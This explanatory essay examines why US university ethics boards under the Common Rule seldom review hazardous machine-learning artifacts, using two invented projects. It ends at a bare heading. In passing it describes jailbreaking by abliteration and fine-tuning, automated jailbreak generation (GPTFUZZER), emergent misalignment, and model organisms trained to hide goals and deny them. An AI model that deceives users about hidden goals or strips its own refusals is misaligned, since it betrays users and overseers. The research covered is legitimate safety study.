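# Why University Institutional Review Boards Rarely Have Jurisdiction Over Machine Learning Model Artifacts

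## What an institutional review board is and what a hazardous model artifact is

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve covered research on human subjects before it begins. In the United States, its authority rests on the Common Rule, a federal policy that many agencies share. The Department of Health and Human Services' version is in the Code of Federal Regulations at 45 CFR 46, subpart A.

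A model artifact is a product of machine learning research that someone can store, copy and run. The term mainly refers to a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, but it also covers the data and code that reproduce them. Some laboratories make dangerous artifacts on purpose, such as language models that no longer refuse harmful requests or models with a bad trait that researchers want to study. At a US university, such work can go ahead without IRB review. What Congress and the health department wanted the boards to do helps explain why.

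### Tuskegee and the rules that followed

In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute, began recording the natural course of syphilis in a study of 600 Black men, 399 with the disease and 201 without. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives the history in *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and gave them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance for taking part. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. The study went on until 1972, when an Associated Press story led a senior health official to appoint a review panel. The panel called the study "ethically unjustified" because its results were meagre compared with the known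 risks to the men, and the government ended it that November.

In 1974, Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a national commission to identify basic principles for research on people. CDC's *Effects on Research* reports that, from that year, researchers funded by the federal health department had to obtain voluntary consent and have an IRB review their studies. The commission's Belmont Report followed in 1979 with three principles, all of which the Tuskegee syphilis study had violated. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means keeping harm low and benefit high. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

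In 1991 fifteen other departments and agencies adopted the basic policy of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which is why it is called the Common Rule. The rule stayed almost unchanged until 2017. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), much health research had moved from dealing with patients to analysing their records and stored tissue, so the agencies revised the rule. HHS states that the revised rule took effect on July 19, 2018, and that general compliance was required from January 21, 2019.

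### Who sits on a board and what it can do

The rules for institutional review boards are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). A board must have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including at least one from a scientific field, at least one from outside science, and at least one with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may provide information about it but may not otherwise take part in its review. A board can invite specialists to advise it, but they cannot vote.

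The board can approve a covered project, require changes to it, or refuse it. Approval takes a majority of the members present at a convened meeting. For some low-risk studies, the chair or another experienced member can act alone, but only the full board can refuse a project. The board must give its reasons for a refusal in writing and let the researcher respond. After approval, the board reviews many of the riskier studies again at least once a year, and it can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or if subjects come to unexpected serious harm. University officials may block an approved study, but they may not approve one that the board has not.

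The federal rule that gives an IRB its veto applies to human subjects research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A university that does such research with agency money must, unless the work is exempt, give the government a written assurance that it will comply. One assurance on file with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the health department office that interprets and enforces the rule, can serve for the other agencies too. For each non-exempt study, the university then normally certifies that an IRB has approved it, and the work cannot start before that.

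Federal requirements for IRB review have long been tied to funding. *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research*, a National Academies report, compares successive wordings of the regulation. The 1974 version covered the department's own grants and contracts. In 1979 the department proposed also requiring IRB review of unfunded human research at any institution that received its money for human research, but it dropped the proposal in 1981. Where no federal agency is involved, a board's authority over a project therefore usually depends on something else, such as the university's own policy.

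A federal grant alone does not give a board jurisdiction. The research must also involve a human subject, roughly a living person about whom the researcher obtains information, so a grant that pays only for training a model does not bring the model before a board.

### Weights, fine-tuning and models built to misbehave

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares a model's weights to knobs and dials that determine how it processes information. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has all of them can run the model and alter it. One way to alter it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change the model's behaviour. Developers use fine-tuning, among other methods, to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Someone else with the weights can use fine-tuning to undo that work.

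A jailbroken model is one whose trained refusals someone has removed or bypassed. Some jailbreaks use only clever wording and leave the weights unchanged. Others change the weights, so every copy of the modified model includes the change. The best-known jailbreak of this second kind is called "abliteration". Michigan Public reported that Hugging Face, a site where people share models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of 8,608 repositories of modified models, included tests of 20 representative modified models on unsafe prompts. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of these prompts on average, and the modified ones with substantially more.

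Some researchers use jailbroken models in their experiments. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines where in a model the ability to produce harmful answers is located. The experiment required models that gave harmful answers, so the team, from Harvard, Princeton and other institutions, made jailbroken versions of openly available models and collected their harmful answers. They then scored every weight by how much it contributed to those answers, and set to zero the weights that contributed most to harmful answers but little to ordinary tasks. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply cut harmful compliance, even under strong jailbreaks, and left most other abilities intact. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely brought the behaviour back, so the method is not yet a defence.

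A deliberately misaligned model is one that researchers train to have a bad goal or trait so that they can study it. It is also called a "model organism", a term from biology for a species, such as the fruit fly or mouse, that researchers study in place of the one they want to understand. In the 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a team at the AI company Anthropic argued for building such models. At the time, there was almost no strong evidence for the failures that worried the team most, such as a system deceiving the people training it. They proposed producing these failures in the laboratory to learn what causes them and to test which remedies work on a fault known to be present.

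The last of these reasons is the most persuasive, because nobody can score a lie detector without knowing when the model is lying. *Did you lie?* (2026) catalogues the trained organisms used in recent lie-detection and auditing research. One collection it lists, AuditBench, covers 14 hidden behaviours, and its models are also trained not to confess to them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) compares this work to medicine, where nobody develops antiviral drugs without studying a virus.

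It is less certain how much a model organism reveals about ordinary models. One commenter on the Anthropic post doubted that early, contrived examples reveal much about what will happen in practice. *Did you lie?* also concedes that, for many open models, it is hard to rule out that the organism has merely learned to give certain outputs on cue and holds no hidden belief. These doubts bear on the scientific value of the work, but they do not make the resulting model any safer to leave unsecured.

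### What 800 wrong trivia answers did

Making a misaligned model can take surprisingly few resources. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on insecure computer code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". This effect is now called emergent misalignment, and a version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding and later work on it.

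*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes one such project at the University of Stuttgart. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and other copies on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to reverse the damage by fine-tuning the same models again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they gave the models 320 provocative prompts, collected ten answers to each, and had another copy of GPT-4.1 grade the answers for harm, counting only the worst of the ten.

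On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models averaged 0.07. The average was 0.71 after training on the wrong trivia and 0.39 after training on the insecure code. The models produced stereotypes, incitement to violence and hazardous advice, none of which was in the trivia. Retraining on correct answers lowered the trivia models' average only to 0.43. The largest trivia model improved from 0.80 to 0.18, but the smallest code model got slightly worse, going from 0.21 to 0.23. All these figures are higher because they count only the worst of ten answers, so a person who asked once would usually see something milder. The stages are still comparable because the original models were tested the same way.

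The team tested whether a damaged model can report its own condition, with the aim of making models safer. The models did this fairly well, and their self-ratings correlated with measured harm (rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models). If this result holds up, developers could question a model as one check on its safety. The study had no human participants. The prompts came from a benchmark, models answered them, and a model graded the answers. US rules don't ordinarily apply in Stuttgart, but a laboratory in Ohio could run the same study.

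Later work suggests that the effect is easy to produce, sometimes by accident. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on wrong career advice, and about 45% of its answers were misaligned. They counted every answer, so the figure is not directly comparable with Stuttgart's. About 5% of the training examples were enough to reach roughly the same rate, and every model they tested became misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found broad misalignment after training on harmless statements that the model already treated as false. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) at Stanford optimised models to win over simulated audiences, and on social media a 7.5% gain in engagement came with an unintended 188.6% increase in disinformation.

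So a reviewer cannot reliably pick out these projects by their stated aim, or by reading through the training data.

### What makes an artifact hazardous

A drug trial mainly endangers the people who take the drug, but a model's dangers can begin after the paper is published, when someone other than the researchers runs it. This can happen if the laboratory publishes the weights, a student takes a copy to a new job, or an intruder breaks into the server.

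Control over a model depends on who holds the weights. As Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, a company that hosts a model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it for what. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. OpenAI hosted the Stuttgart models, so it could switch them off, but the team also made its fine-tuning datasets available, and another group could use them to train something similar. The jailbroken models in the study by Orgad and colleagues came from open weights, which a laboratory can keep on its own machines and which nobody can recall once they have spread.

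An artifact is "hazardous" here if it could help someone do serious harm that they could not easily do otherwise. Many model organisms only say vile things in tests and would not qualify. The degree of hazard varies widely. Thousands of abliterated models are available to download, so another one based on an old, weak model adds almost nothing to what a criminal can already get. A jailbroken version of a much more capable model would be more hazardous, as would a cheaper way of making one.

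The people at risk from hazardous artifacts are mostly not subjects of the study that produced them. Review boards have focused on subjects from the start. The 1974 regulation required a committee to decide whether "these subjects will be placed at risk". Boards still concentrate on direct effects on subjects and are less concerned with a study's downstream applications, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). *ESR* (2021), a paper from Stanford, reports that most AI research falls outside the boards' purview because boards there and at similar universities do not treat research on an algorithm as research on human subjects. The AI questions that the Congressional Research Service raised for lawmakers in April 2026 were also about people's data. It asked whether the rule protects people whose private information goes into AI applications,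 and whether AI makes it too easy to re-identify them. Someone who loses their savings to a fraud run on a leaked model may never have given the researchers any data or been asked for consent.

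## How to decide whether building a model is human subjects research

A researcher who plans to build a jailbroken or deliberately misaligned model needs to know, before starting, whether the university's IRB must approve the work. The answer depends on two definitions in section 46.102 of the Common Rule and a list of exemptions in section 46.104. OHRP's *What Is Human Subjects Research?*, a training lesson, turns these into three questions, to take in this order:

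1. Does the activity count as research?
2. If it does, is anyone a human subject of it?
3. If someone is, does an exemption cover the project?

If the activity is not research, or if it involves no human subjects, the Common Rule does not apply and no IRB has to review it. The questions that decide this are not about how dangerous the finished product could be. HHS published them as flow charts in 2020, but warned that the charts are generalisations and that anyone making a final decision should consider the regulation's full text.

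Two invented projects show how the test works on models. In Project A, a doctoral student downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can get) and fine-tunes it to stop refusing harmful requests. The training data is 2,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, all written by another model. The student then runs 300 test prompts, a few of which ask for the home address or medical history of a person with a made-up name. A third model grades the answers. The student plans to write a paper on how easily refusal training can be removed.

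In Project B, a laboratory fine-tunes the same open-weight model to steer customers towards one fictional company's products while denying that it has any preference. A second model writes all the training documents and plays the customers. The laboratory then tests whether auditing tools can find the hidden goal.

Both projects have a grant from an agency that follows the Common Rule, so neither falls outside the rule for lack of federal money. Nobody outside the research teams rates an answer or talks to either model. Involving paid raters, test users or bystanders would change the analysis.

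### Is it research?

Under HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, research is "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Development, testing and evaluation can all count. OHRP describes a systematic investigation as methodical, probably with a hypothesis, a research question and a plan for collecting and analysing data.

Generalizable knowledge is harder to define. Publication does not decide it, because much published work is not research in this sense, and some research is never published. According to OHRP's *What is Research and What it isn't?*, physicians who write up one patient with puzzling symptoms for a journal are not doing research, but they are if they gather several such cases to test whether the patients share a disease. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research*, a training session from UC San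 Diego's IRB office, Pratt (2025) said that a chatbot that teaches French only to its maker is probably systematic but not generalizable, while one that can teach anybody French is probably both.

Some developers have argued that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm is not aimed at generalizable knowledge. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the US health secretary until 2025, accepted this argument only where the algorithm will never be used beyond the original dataset (*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, 2022). The committee compared a tool meant for other people, or for data not yet collected, to a new diagnostic test, and thought the tool should get the same oversight.

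The definition also excludes four kinds of activity: journalism and scholarship about specific individuals, public health surveillance, criminal justice work, and authorised operations in support of national security. The national security exclusion covers operational activities, as each agency determines them, so it would be a poor fit for a university experiment meant to inform the field, even if the laboratory is jailbreaking models for a defence agency.

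Projects A and B are both research because each has a question, a method and measurements, and each is meant to teach other people something about language models in general. If the student had jailbroken the model out of curiosity, with no wider question in mind, it would not have been research and the test would have ended here, even though the weights would have been just as dangerous.

### Is there a living individual, and is the information about them?

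A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator (whether professional or student)" obtains certain information in the course of research. The investigator may obtain "information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then use, study or analyse them. A person is also a human subject if the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about them, even without any contact. Because the definition includes students, a doctoral student counts as an investigator, which matters for Project A.

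A human subject must be a living individual, so dead people don't qualify, even when the records name them. In one of OHRP's examples, a researcher reviews the identifiable medical records of 400 women who died of COVID-19, and this is not human subjects research. A model is not a living individual either, although some philosophers have proposed IRB-like review for the sake of AI systems themselves.

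The information must also be about the person, whether or not that person provides it. In OHRP's example, if an investigator asks mothers questions only about their newborns, only the newborns are human subjects. If the investigator also asks what the mothers think of their babies' behaviour, the mothers are subjects too. The same question arises with staff surveys. Pratt described farm workers answering questions about their farm's policy on antibiotics, and left open whether the answers are about the workers or the farm.

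An officer could normally close the file on Project B at this point. The training documents describe a fictional company, the customers are simulated, and the transcripts are about the model. The laboratory obtains a good deal of information, but none of it is about a living person. The only possible complication is the data the model's original developer trained it on, which affects Project A just as much.

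Project A's fine-tuning data is also fictional, but the officer continues the review because of the test prompts. A model that never refuses might answer a question about a made-up person with a real person's details.

### Is there intervention or interaction?

Interaction includes "communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject". It can be electronic, so an online questionnaire qualifies. Intervention covers physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and changes made to a subject's surroundings for the research. One of Pratt's examples is putting scents in classrooms on exam day to see how the students do.

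The student in Project A may get answers that read like a person's, but prompting the model is not interaction in this sense because the model is not a human subject. Fine-tuning is not an intervention either, because the student is altering a file.

Small changes to the data collection would give a different result. Interviewing adults to train an AI to speak like a human also produces a model, but Pratt classed it as human subjects research because the researcher interacts with the interviewees. An officer therefore has to ask how the team will get its training data rather than rely on a project title such as "fine-tuning a conversational model".

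### Is there identifiable private information?

A project without intervention or interaction can still involve human subjects if the researcher has information about someone that is both private and identifiable.

Private information covers behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect not to be watched or recorded. It also covers information that a person gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. The information is identifiable if the investigator knows who the person is or can "readily" find out. OHRP says this depends on context. Unlike HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, this definition has no fixed list of identifiers to delete.

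The test depends on what the investigator can work out, so the same records can involve human subjects for one team and not for another. Marshall University's *Guide For Determining When Protocols Involving Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens* restates OHRP's advice on coded data, in which a number replaces each name and somebody holds the key linking them. Research on such data does not involve human subjects if nobody collected the data for this project through contact with living people and the researchers cannot readily identify anyone, for example because the keyholder has agreed never to give them the key. Pratt reached the same result for a de-identified dataset used to train an algorithm to detect bias, because the data was about individuals but the project involved no contact with them and no identifiable information.

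Emory University's training on AI review (2026) includes a case in which researchers fine-tune a language model on local clinical notes to predict Alzheimer's risk. The computation resembles that of Projects A and B, but the notes describe patients who confided in a doctor. Many of these patients are alive, and a team with access to the raw notes can presumably identify them. The project is therefore human subjects research, even though nobody on the team meets a patient.

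Project A has no such records. Its requests and answers are synthetic, and the people named in its test prompts do not exist. If the answers contain only invented details, the project does not meet the last part of the definition of a human subject, so there is no need to ask whether it is exempt.

### Personal data in the base model

Projects A and B both start from a model that its developer trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped from the web. Some of that text is about living people, and language models can memorise and repeat passages. Did the student obtain identifiable private information by downloading the weights?

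The definition does not mention weights, so whether they count as identifiable private information depends on its general terms. It can be argued that they do. If someone can extract a patient's name and diagnosis from a file of weights, the file looks like a medical record stored in an unusual format. Marshall University's guide defines "obtaining" to include using identifiable private information for research, whatever its source and even if the investigator already has it.

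The argument that obtaining a model's weights is not human subjects research is stronger, at least for a team that does not try to extract personal information from them. The investigator must be able to readily ascertain a person's identity, and nobody can read a name off billions of numbers. Extracting a memorised passage takes deliberate effort, and the person who does it still has to work out whether the passage is real training data or made up. The opposing argument is also too broad, because it would mean that a chemist who obtained the same weights to tidy up some code was doing human subjects research.

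A project can come to involve human subjects if the model reveals personal details. Marshall's guide covers a researcher working with coded data who unexpectedly learns who someone is. From then on, the project involves human subjects and needs IRB review unless it is exempt. The same reasoning applies to language models, although the guide was not written for them. Suppose the model in Project A answers a prompt about a made-up patient with what appears to be a real man's diagnosis and the name of his clinic. If the student keeps that answer and analyses it, Project A has probably acquired a human subject. The student should ask the IRB office before doing anything else with the answer. A study that sets out to extract private records from a model raises this issue from the start.

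Much of what a model has memorised was already public, and public information is not private information, even when it names someone. A newspaper profile is an easy case, but a hospital file that a thief has posted online is harder. The patient gave that information for treatment and could reasonably expect it to stay confidential, and the theft does not obviously make that expectation less reasonable. Telling an officer that the data came from the web is therefore not a complete answer, and a team that scrapes its own training data should know roughly what is in it.

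SACHRP thought it was still possible to distinguish public from private information, but doubted that the distinction was ethically meaningful, because people now have to share information online that used to be private to take part in ordinary life. It asked the health secretary to consider a more nuanced definition. It also thought that much AI research complied with the rule without adequately protecting the people whose data it used.

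The 2018 revision of the Common Rule added the word "generates" to the definition of a human subject. SACHRP considered this appropriate because someone who combines several datasets can identify people whom no single dataset identifies. The revised rule also required the agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means within a year, and at least every four years after that. They also had to assess which techniques generate identifiable private information and publish a list of those techniques. In October 2022 SACHRP called the re-examination overdue.

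"Generates" may be the most important word in the definition for people who build models. Suppose the student in Project A decided to test whether the jailbroken model could work out who had written a set of anonymous posts about mental illness. Even if every post were public, a correct answer would connect a living person to facts they had deliberately kept separate from their name, and the student would have generated that connection. An officer should treat such a study as human subjects research.

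False statements are harder to classify. A jailbroken model might generate text saying that a real, named professor has a criminal record when she has none. This could hurt her if the student published it, but it is doubtful whether made-up information counts as her private information, and the regulation does not settle the question.

### The dispute over "about whom"

IRB professionals disagree about how much the words "about whom" should narrow the definition of a human subject. Stanford's boards, which exclude research on algorithms, take the words to mean that the study itself must be about a human subject, according to *ESR*. In its training slides, the hospital system OSF HealthCare similarly distinguishes datasets that researchers use to model human behaviour or understand people from datasets that contain human data but serve another purpose.

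In 2022, SACHRP considered whether pictures of faces collected from websites are "about" the people in them when the researcher is studying human faces in general and has no interest in any one person. The committee compared this to collecting laboratory results from volunteers to establish the normal range for a blood test, where the "about whom" wording applies even though the researcher isn't interested in any particular volunteer. SACHRP concluded that the rule's drafters had not intended a separate inquiry into whether identifiable private information is about an individual. Such an inquiry would also make determinations slower and more complicated for no good reason.

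An officer can follow SACHRP here and still accept OHRP's lesson that the phrase "about whom" is important, because the two address different points. OHRP uses its example of mothers and babies to distinguish the person described from the person who answers the questions. SACHRP was asking whether the researcher must also be curious about the person described.

The Stanford reading is harder to reconcile with the text. In the regulation, "about whom" refers to the information the investigator obtains, not the topic of the study. A team that calibrates a new blood analyser on samples from a hundred volunteers is studying a machine, but the volunteers are still human subjects. By the same logic, the patients whose notes train the Alzheimer's model are subjects even if the resulting paper is entirely about the model. *ESR* describes the Stanford boards' approach in only a sentence or two, so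 they may well handle such a case correctly in practice. But as a general test, asking whether the topic is an algorithm would miss projects that the definition covers.

SACHRP's opinion was advice to the health secretary and does not bind any board. A university unsure which reading to follow would be safer with SACHRP's, since the result of being wrong is some unnecessary paperwork. PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, hosts a working group that has a worksheet on whether the secondary use of data in AI involves human subjects.

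Projects A and B are not human subjects research on either reading. The Stanford reading excludes them because they study algorithms, and SACHRP's excludes them because they involve no identifiable private information. When asked what was unique about AI in deciding whether the Common Rule applies, SACHRP replied that the regulations leave a board little "wiggle room". It thought the better question was whether the current definitions let boards protect individuals and groups adequately. It also acknowledged that much AI research would not count as involving human subjects.

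### "Exempt" is a different answer

Under the regulation, exempt research involves human subjects, but only in ways that fall within one or more of eight listed categories. It is exempt from most of the regulation's requirements, though it must still meet the conditions of its category, and a few categories require a limited IRB review. Researchers sometimes use "exempt" more broadly, for any project that the board does not review in full.

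In Pratt's AI examples, the interviews to train a more human-sounding AI would be exempt under the category for surveys and interviews. A study in which adults talk to a person and an AI and try to guess which is which would be exempt under the category for benign behavioural interventions. A study that uses AI to find trends in student records could be exempt as secondary research, which uses information collected for another purpose.

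SACHRP thought the secondary research exemption could cover much of AI research, because it applies where the information is publicly available or where the researcher records it so that nobody can readily identify the people in it. According to the committee, a study of existing data needs IRB review only if the data is not public, the investigator can readily identify people in it, and neither HIPAA nor the federal Privacy Act already protects it. Even the Alzheimer's model might be exempt under the Common Rule if HIPAA governs the use of the notes.

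A project that uses only de-identified data may still need IRB review, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own definitions. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, which uses the federal government's new term for AI, explains that FDA rules do not distinguish between identifiable and de-identified data. A project that uses machine learning on human data to detect people who might develop a disease therefore needs IRB review from the training stage, even if nobody could identify the people in the data. An officer should ask about medical uses before closing any file. Neither Project A nor Project B has a medical use.

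The correct entry for both projects is "not human subjects research" rather than "exempt". An exempt study has participants, and OHRP reminds researchers that they still have ethical responsibilities to those participants. If the plan changes, the study may no longer qualify for its exemption category, so HHS recommends that universities have a policy for evaluating such changes. Projects A and B have no participants and would need a new determination only if someone brought people or personal data into them.

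### Who makes the determination

The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a project is human subjects research or whether it is exempt. At most universities, staff in the IRB office or the wider human research protection programme decide, usually without the board seeing the file.

OHRP's *Nothing Basic About It, But We'll Try to Make It So* recommends that investigators not make these decisions themselves. It suggests that a university designate someone who knows the regulations, such as an IRB professional, partly for consistency and partly to avoid trouble with the federal government. An official determination can also help the researcher when the rule requires no IRB review, because many reputable journals want evidence of an independent ethics review and the determination can serve as that evidence.

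The regulations do not forbid investigators to decide for themselves whether their research is exempt, but OHRP has long advised against it because of the conflict of interest. A university may still give investigators a checklist or web form with plain yes-or-no questions and let them start as soon as they file it, provided the procedure produces correct results. The record should name the exemption category. HHS has the final say on whether studies it conducts or supports are exempt.

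So the student in Project A would break no federal rule by reading the definitions, correctly concluding that they do not apply, and proceeding. University policy may be stricter, and OHRP tells investigators to check with the IRB office even when the Common Rule does not apply. The request can be short. For a model project, it should state where the training data comes from, whether anyone outside the team will talk to the model or rate its answers, and whether the tests could reveal details about real people. An IRB officer can usually decide from those three facts. The model's capabilities would not affect the decision, so a form limited to what the officer needs may not mention them.

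### What boards and authors do in practice

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest published example. The team, from Northwestern University and Ant Group, built a program that generates jailbreak prompts automatically. It starts from prompts that people have written and shared online, alters them, tries the results on a target model, and keeps the ones that work. Even when it started from prompts that had failed, its success rate was over 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2.

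Before they began, the researchers asked the IRB for guidance. They report being told that the study did not involve human subjects and so did not need IRB approval. This fits the definition, because the original prompts were not about the people who wrote them. Those people were no more human subjects than the mothers in OHRP's example who answer questions only about their babies.

The researchers also took precautions that the IRB's answer did not require. Before publishing, they warned the companies whose closed models they had tested, and they gave the jailbreak prompts only to people with verified educational email addresses. *GPTFUZZER* produced prompts rather than altered weights, but the board's reported reasoning does not depend on that difference, so Project A would presumably get the same answer.

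Most authors report no such exchange with a board. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, includes a question about risks to study participants and IRB approval in its author checklist. *VERA* (2025), which presents a method for jailbreaking language models, answers "NA" (not applicable), explaining that the authors do not experiment with human subjects or require IRB approval. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models reason in obscure programming languages, gives the same answer for much the same reason.

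An "NA" on a checklist is weaker evidence than the reply in *GPTFUZZER*. Under the checklist's guidelines, "NA" means that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects. This is the authors' own statement, and it does not show that anyone in an IRB office looked at the project or that any ethics body cleared it.

The San Diego IRB office's experience supports the same conclusion as the one reported reply and two checklists, although those are not a survey. Pratt's 2025 list of the AI work the office was seeing began with projects that were not human subjects research and with exempt sharing of existing data. The AI studies that reached the full board there as investigational products involved medical devices, and the board judged that most of these devices did not pose a significant risk.

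A university can require more review than the federal rules do. Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires IRB review of any research using either technology, "regardless of human subject involvement", so Projects A and B would both have to go to the board there. The policy adds that most such projects may qualify for exemption, but it uses the word differently from the federal rules, under which only human subjects research can be exempt. It also does not specify what the board should look for in a project without human subjects.

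## When people enter a model project: raters, test users, chat logs and bystanders

Project A, the jailbroken model built from synthetic data, needs no IRB approval as it stands. That could change if the student hired people to grade the answers, replaced the invented requests with real ones, or tested whether the finished model helps anyone do something dangerous. Each of these changes can bring in human subjects, whose involvement the board would need to review.

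The IRB mostly reviews the addition. In the slides *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (2026), Chuan Huang, a radiology professor who has reviewed studies for Emory University's IRB since 2016, says an AI problem becomes an IRB problem when it affects human subjects and could also change a protection the IRB requires or a decision it makes. Errors in a program that outlines brain tumours on old scans are mainly a scientific matter if nobody uses the results to treat the patients. The same kind of error in a chatbot that advises participants about a cancer diagnosis could hurt them, so the board has to consider it. The slides give one reviewer's view, not Emory policy, but the test follows from the regulation's focus on subjects.

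By this test, a model's tendency to explain how to make a poison is not an IRB matter while the model is only stored on a laboratory server, but it can become one when a participant uses the model.

### Fifty paid raters

Suppose the student hires 50 people through a crowdwork website to grade the jailbroken model's 300 answers. Each answer needs ten grades, so each rater reads 60 answers, some of which describe violence or abuse in detail. The student communicates with the raters and uses their grades, so at first glance the raters look like human subjects.

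*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) argues that most raters are not human subjects. It distinguishes information about a worker from information that merely comes from the worker. A rater's report that an answer contains working instructions, for example, is information about the answer. Researchers often label small datasets themselves without being thought of as subjects of their own experiments, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that the same task should not change category when someone is hired to do it. Otherwise every research assistant whose work contributes to a finding would be a human subject, which they consider absurd.

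Raters become subjects when the study is also about them. In one of the paper's examples, workers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how features of the lies related to the writers' age and gender. Project A would also become human subjects research if the student compared how men and women rate threats, or measured how upset the raters were after reading 60 answers. Disagreement among raters is harder to classify. If five of ten raters call an answer harmful, the student may want to know why, and the grades then start to become information about the raters.

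Not all boards draw this distinction. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which interviews about things, products or policies may not count as human subjects research. Loyola University's guidance counted any project with published data and direct or indirect interaction with participants as such research, whatever the information was about. Kaushik and colleagues also cite a finding that only 14 of 703 language-processing papers that used crowdworkers mentioned IRB review or exemption. That figure does not show how many teams broke the rules, since many of the workers were probably not subjects.

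An IRB office would likely determine that plain grading is "not human subjects research", although an officer following guidance like Loyola's would probably disagree. Under that determination, the Common Rule requires no protections for raters, even if the answers they grade are distressing. Kaushik and colleagues would leave raters' protection to employment and workplace safety rules. This is the weakest part of their proposal in practice, because crowdwork platforms often treat workers as independent contractors, who have fewer such protections. A careful laboratory would warn raters about the content, let them skip answers and pay them for the time they worked.

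A study of the raters' reactions would be human subjects research. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions probably would not cover it, because that exemption requires the researcher to have no reason to think that subjects will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing. One experienced reviewer might be able to approve the study if the risk is minimal. The student would normally need informed consent that describes the material, and would have to keep responses confidential and let people stop without penalty.

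Research on raters may also avoid review if two teams do it separately. The first team collects answers from workers, analyses only the answers, and publishes the dataset with an anonymous code for each worker. The second team then uses the codes to study the workers. Both studies may not need review, because the first team did not study the workers and the second had no contact with them and cannot identify them. A single team that did both parts as one study would need review. Researchers have already used public datasets this way, including in one project that trained models to predict which worker had written a given text.

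Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the definition of a human subject, so that a team planning to publish such data would need IRB approval before collecting it. This change would not stop a team from splitting its work into two protocols and keeping the data private, so they also suggest that boards review related studies together. They acknowledge that this is difficult because machine learning researchers often think of their questions after they have collected the data.

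### Ten thousand chat logs

Next, the student replaces the 2,000 invented training requests with 10,000 real conversations, which a chatbot company supplies with account names attached. Users have told the chatbot about debts, illnesses and family quarrels, and many could reasonably expect those conversations to stay private. Although the student never contacts the users, this part of the project is human subjects research because the logs are identifiable private information.

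The company could remove the account names before sharing the logs. If the student then cannot readily identify anyone, the determination may change to "not human subjects research". But people also give their names, employers and home towns in their conversations. If the software used to remove these details misses them in one in every 200 logs, 50 of the 10,000 logs will still identify someone. If a team uses AI to remove identifiers, Huang advises it to tell the board how it will check the results.

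If the student trains on the identifiable logs, the secondary research exemption for information recorded without identities will not apply. The board must review the work, and the student will need either the users' consent or a waiver. To waive consent, the board must find, among other things, that the risk is minimal and that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver or without identifiable data. The board would also want adequate privacy protections, such as limits on who can open the logs and a date for deleting them.

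Here the board's authority can extend to the model itself, because the trained weights may reveal what was in the logs. Huang recommends expert review when a team plans to distribute a model that was trained on identifiable information and might disclose it. In his model answer for a study using clinical notes, the team keeps the weights on a local server, limits access to authorised staff, does not distribute the model, and requires a privacy review before anyone reuses it. A board could impose similar conditions on Project A. This would give it control over a jailbroken model, but only to protect the people in the logs. If the student trained another copy on synthetic data, the privacy reason would not apply to that copy, even though it would answer harmful requests just as readily.

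Training also complicates withdrawal, because deleting someone's conversation from the training folder does not remove its influence from the weights. If a study uses consent, Huang advises researchers to explain what they can and cannot remove after training, and not to promise to retrain the model unless they can.

Researchers who use public posts seldom report consulting a review board. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study of papers that used Reddit data, which found that only 13.9% contained a term such as "institutional review board".

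### A trial of whether the model helps novices

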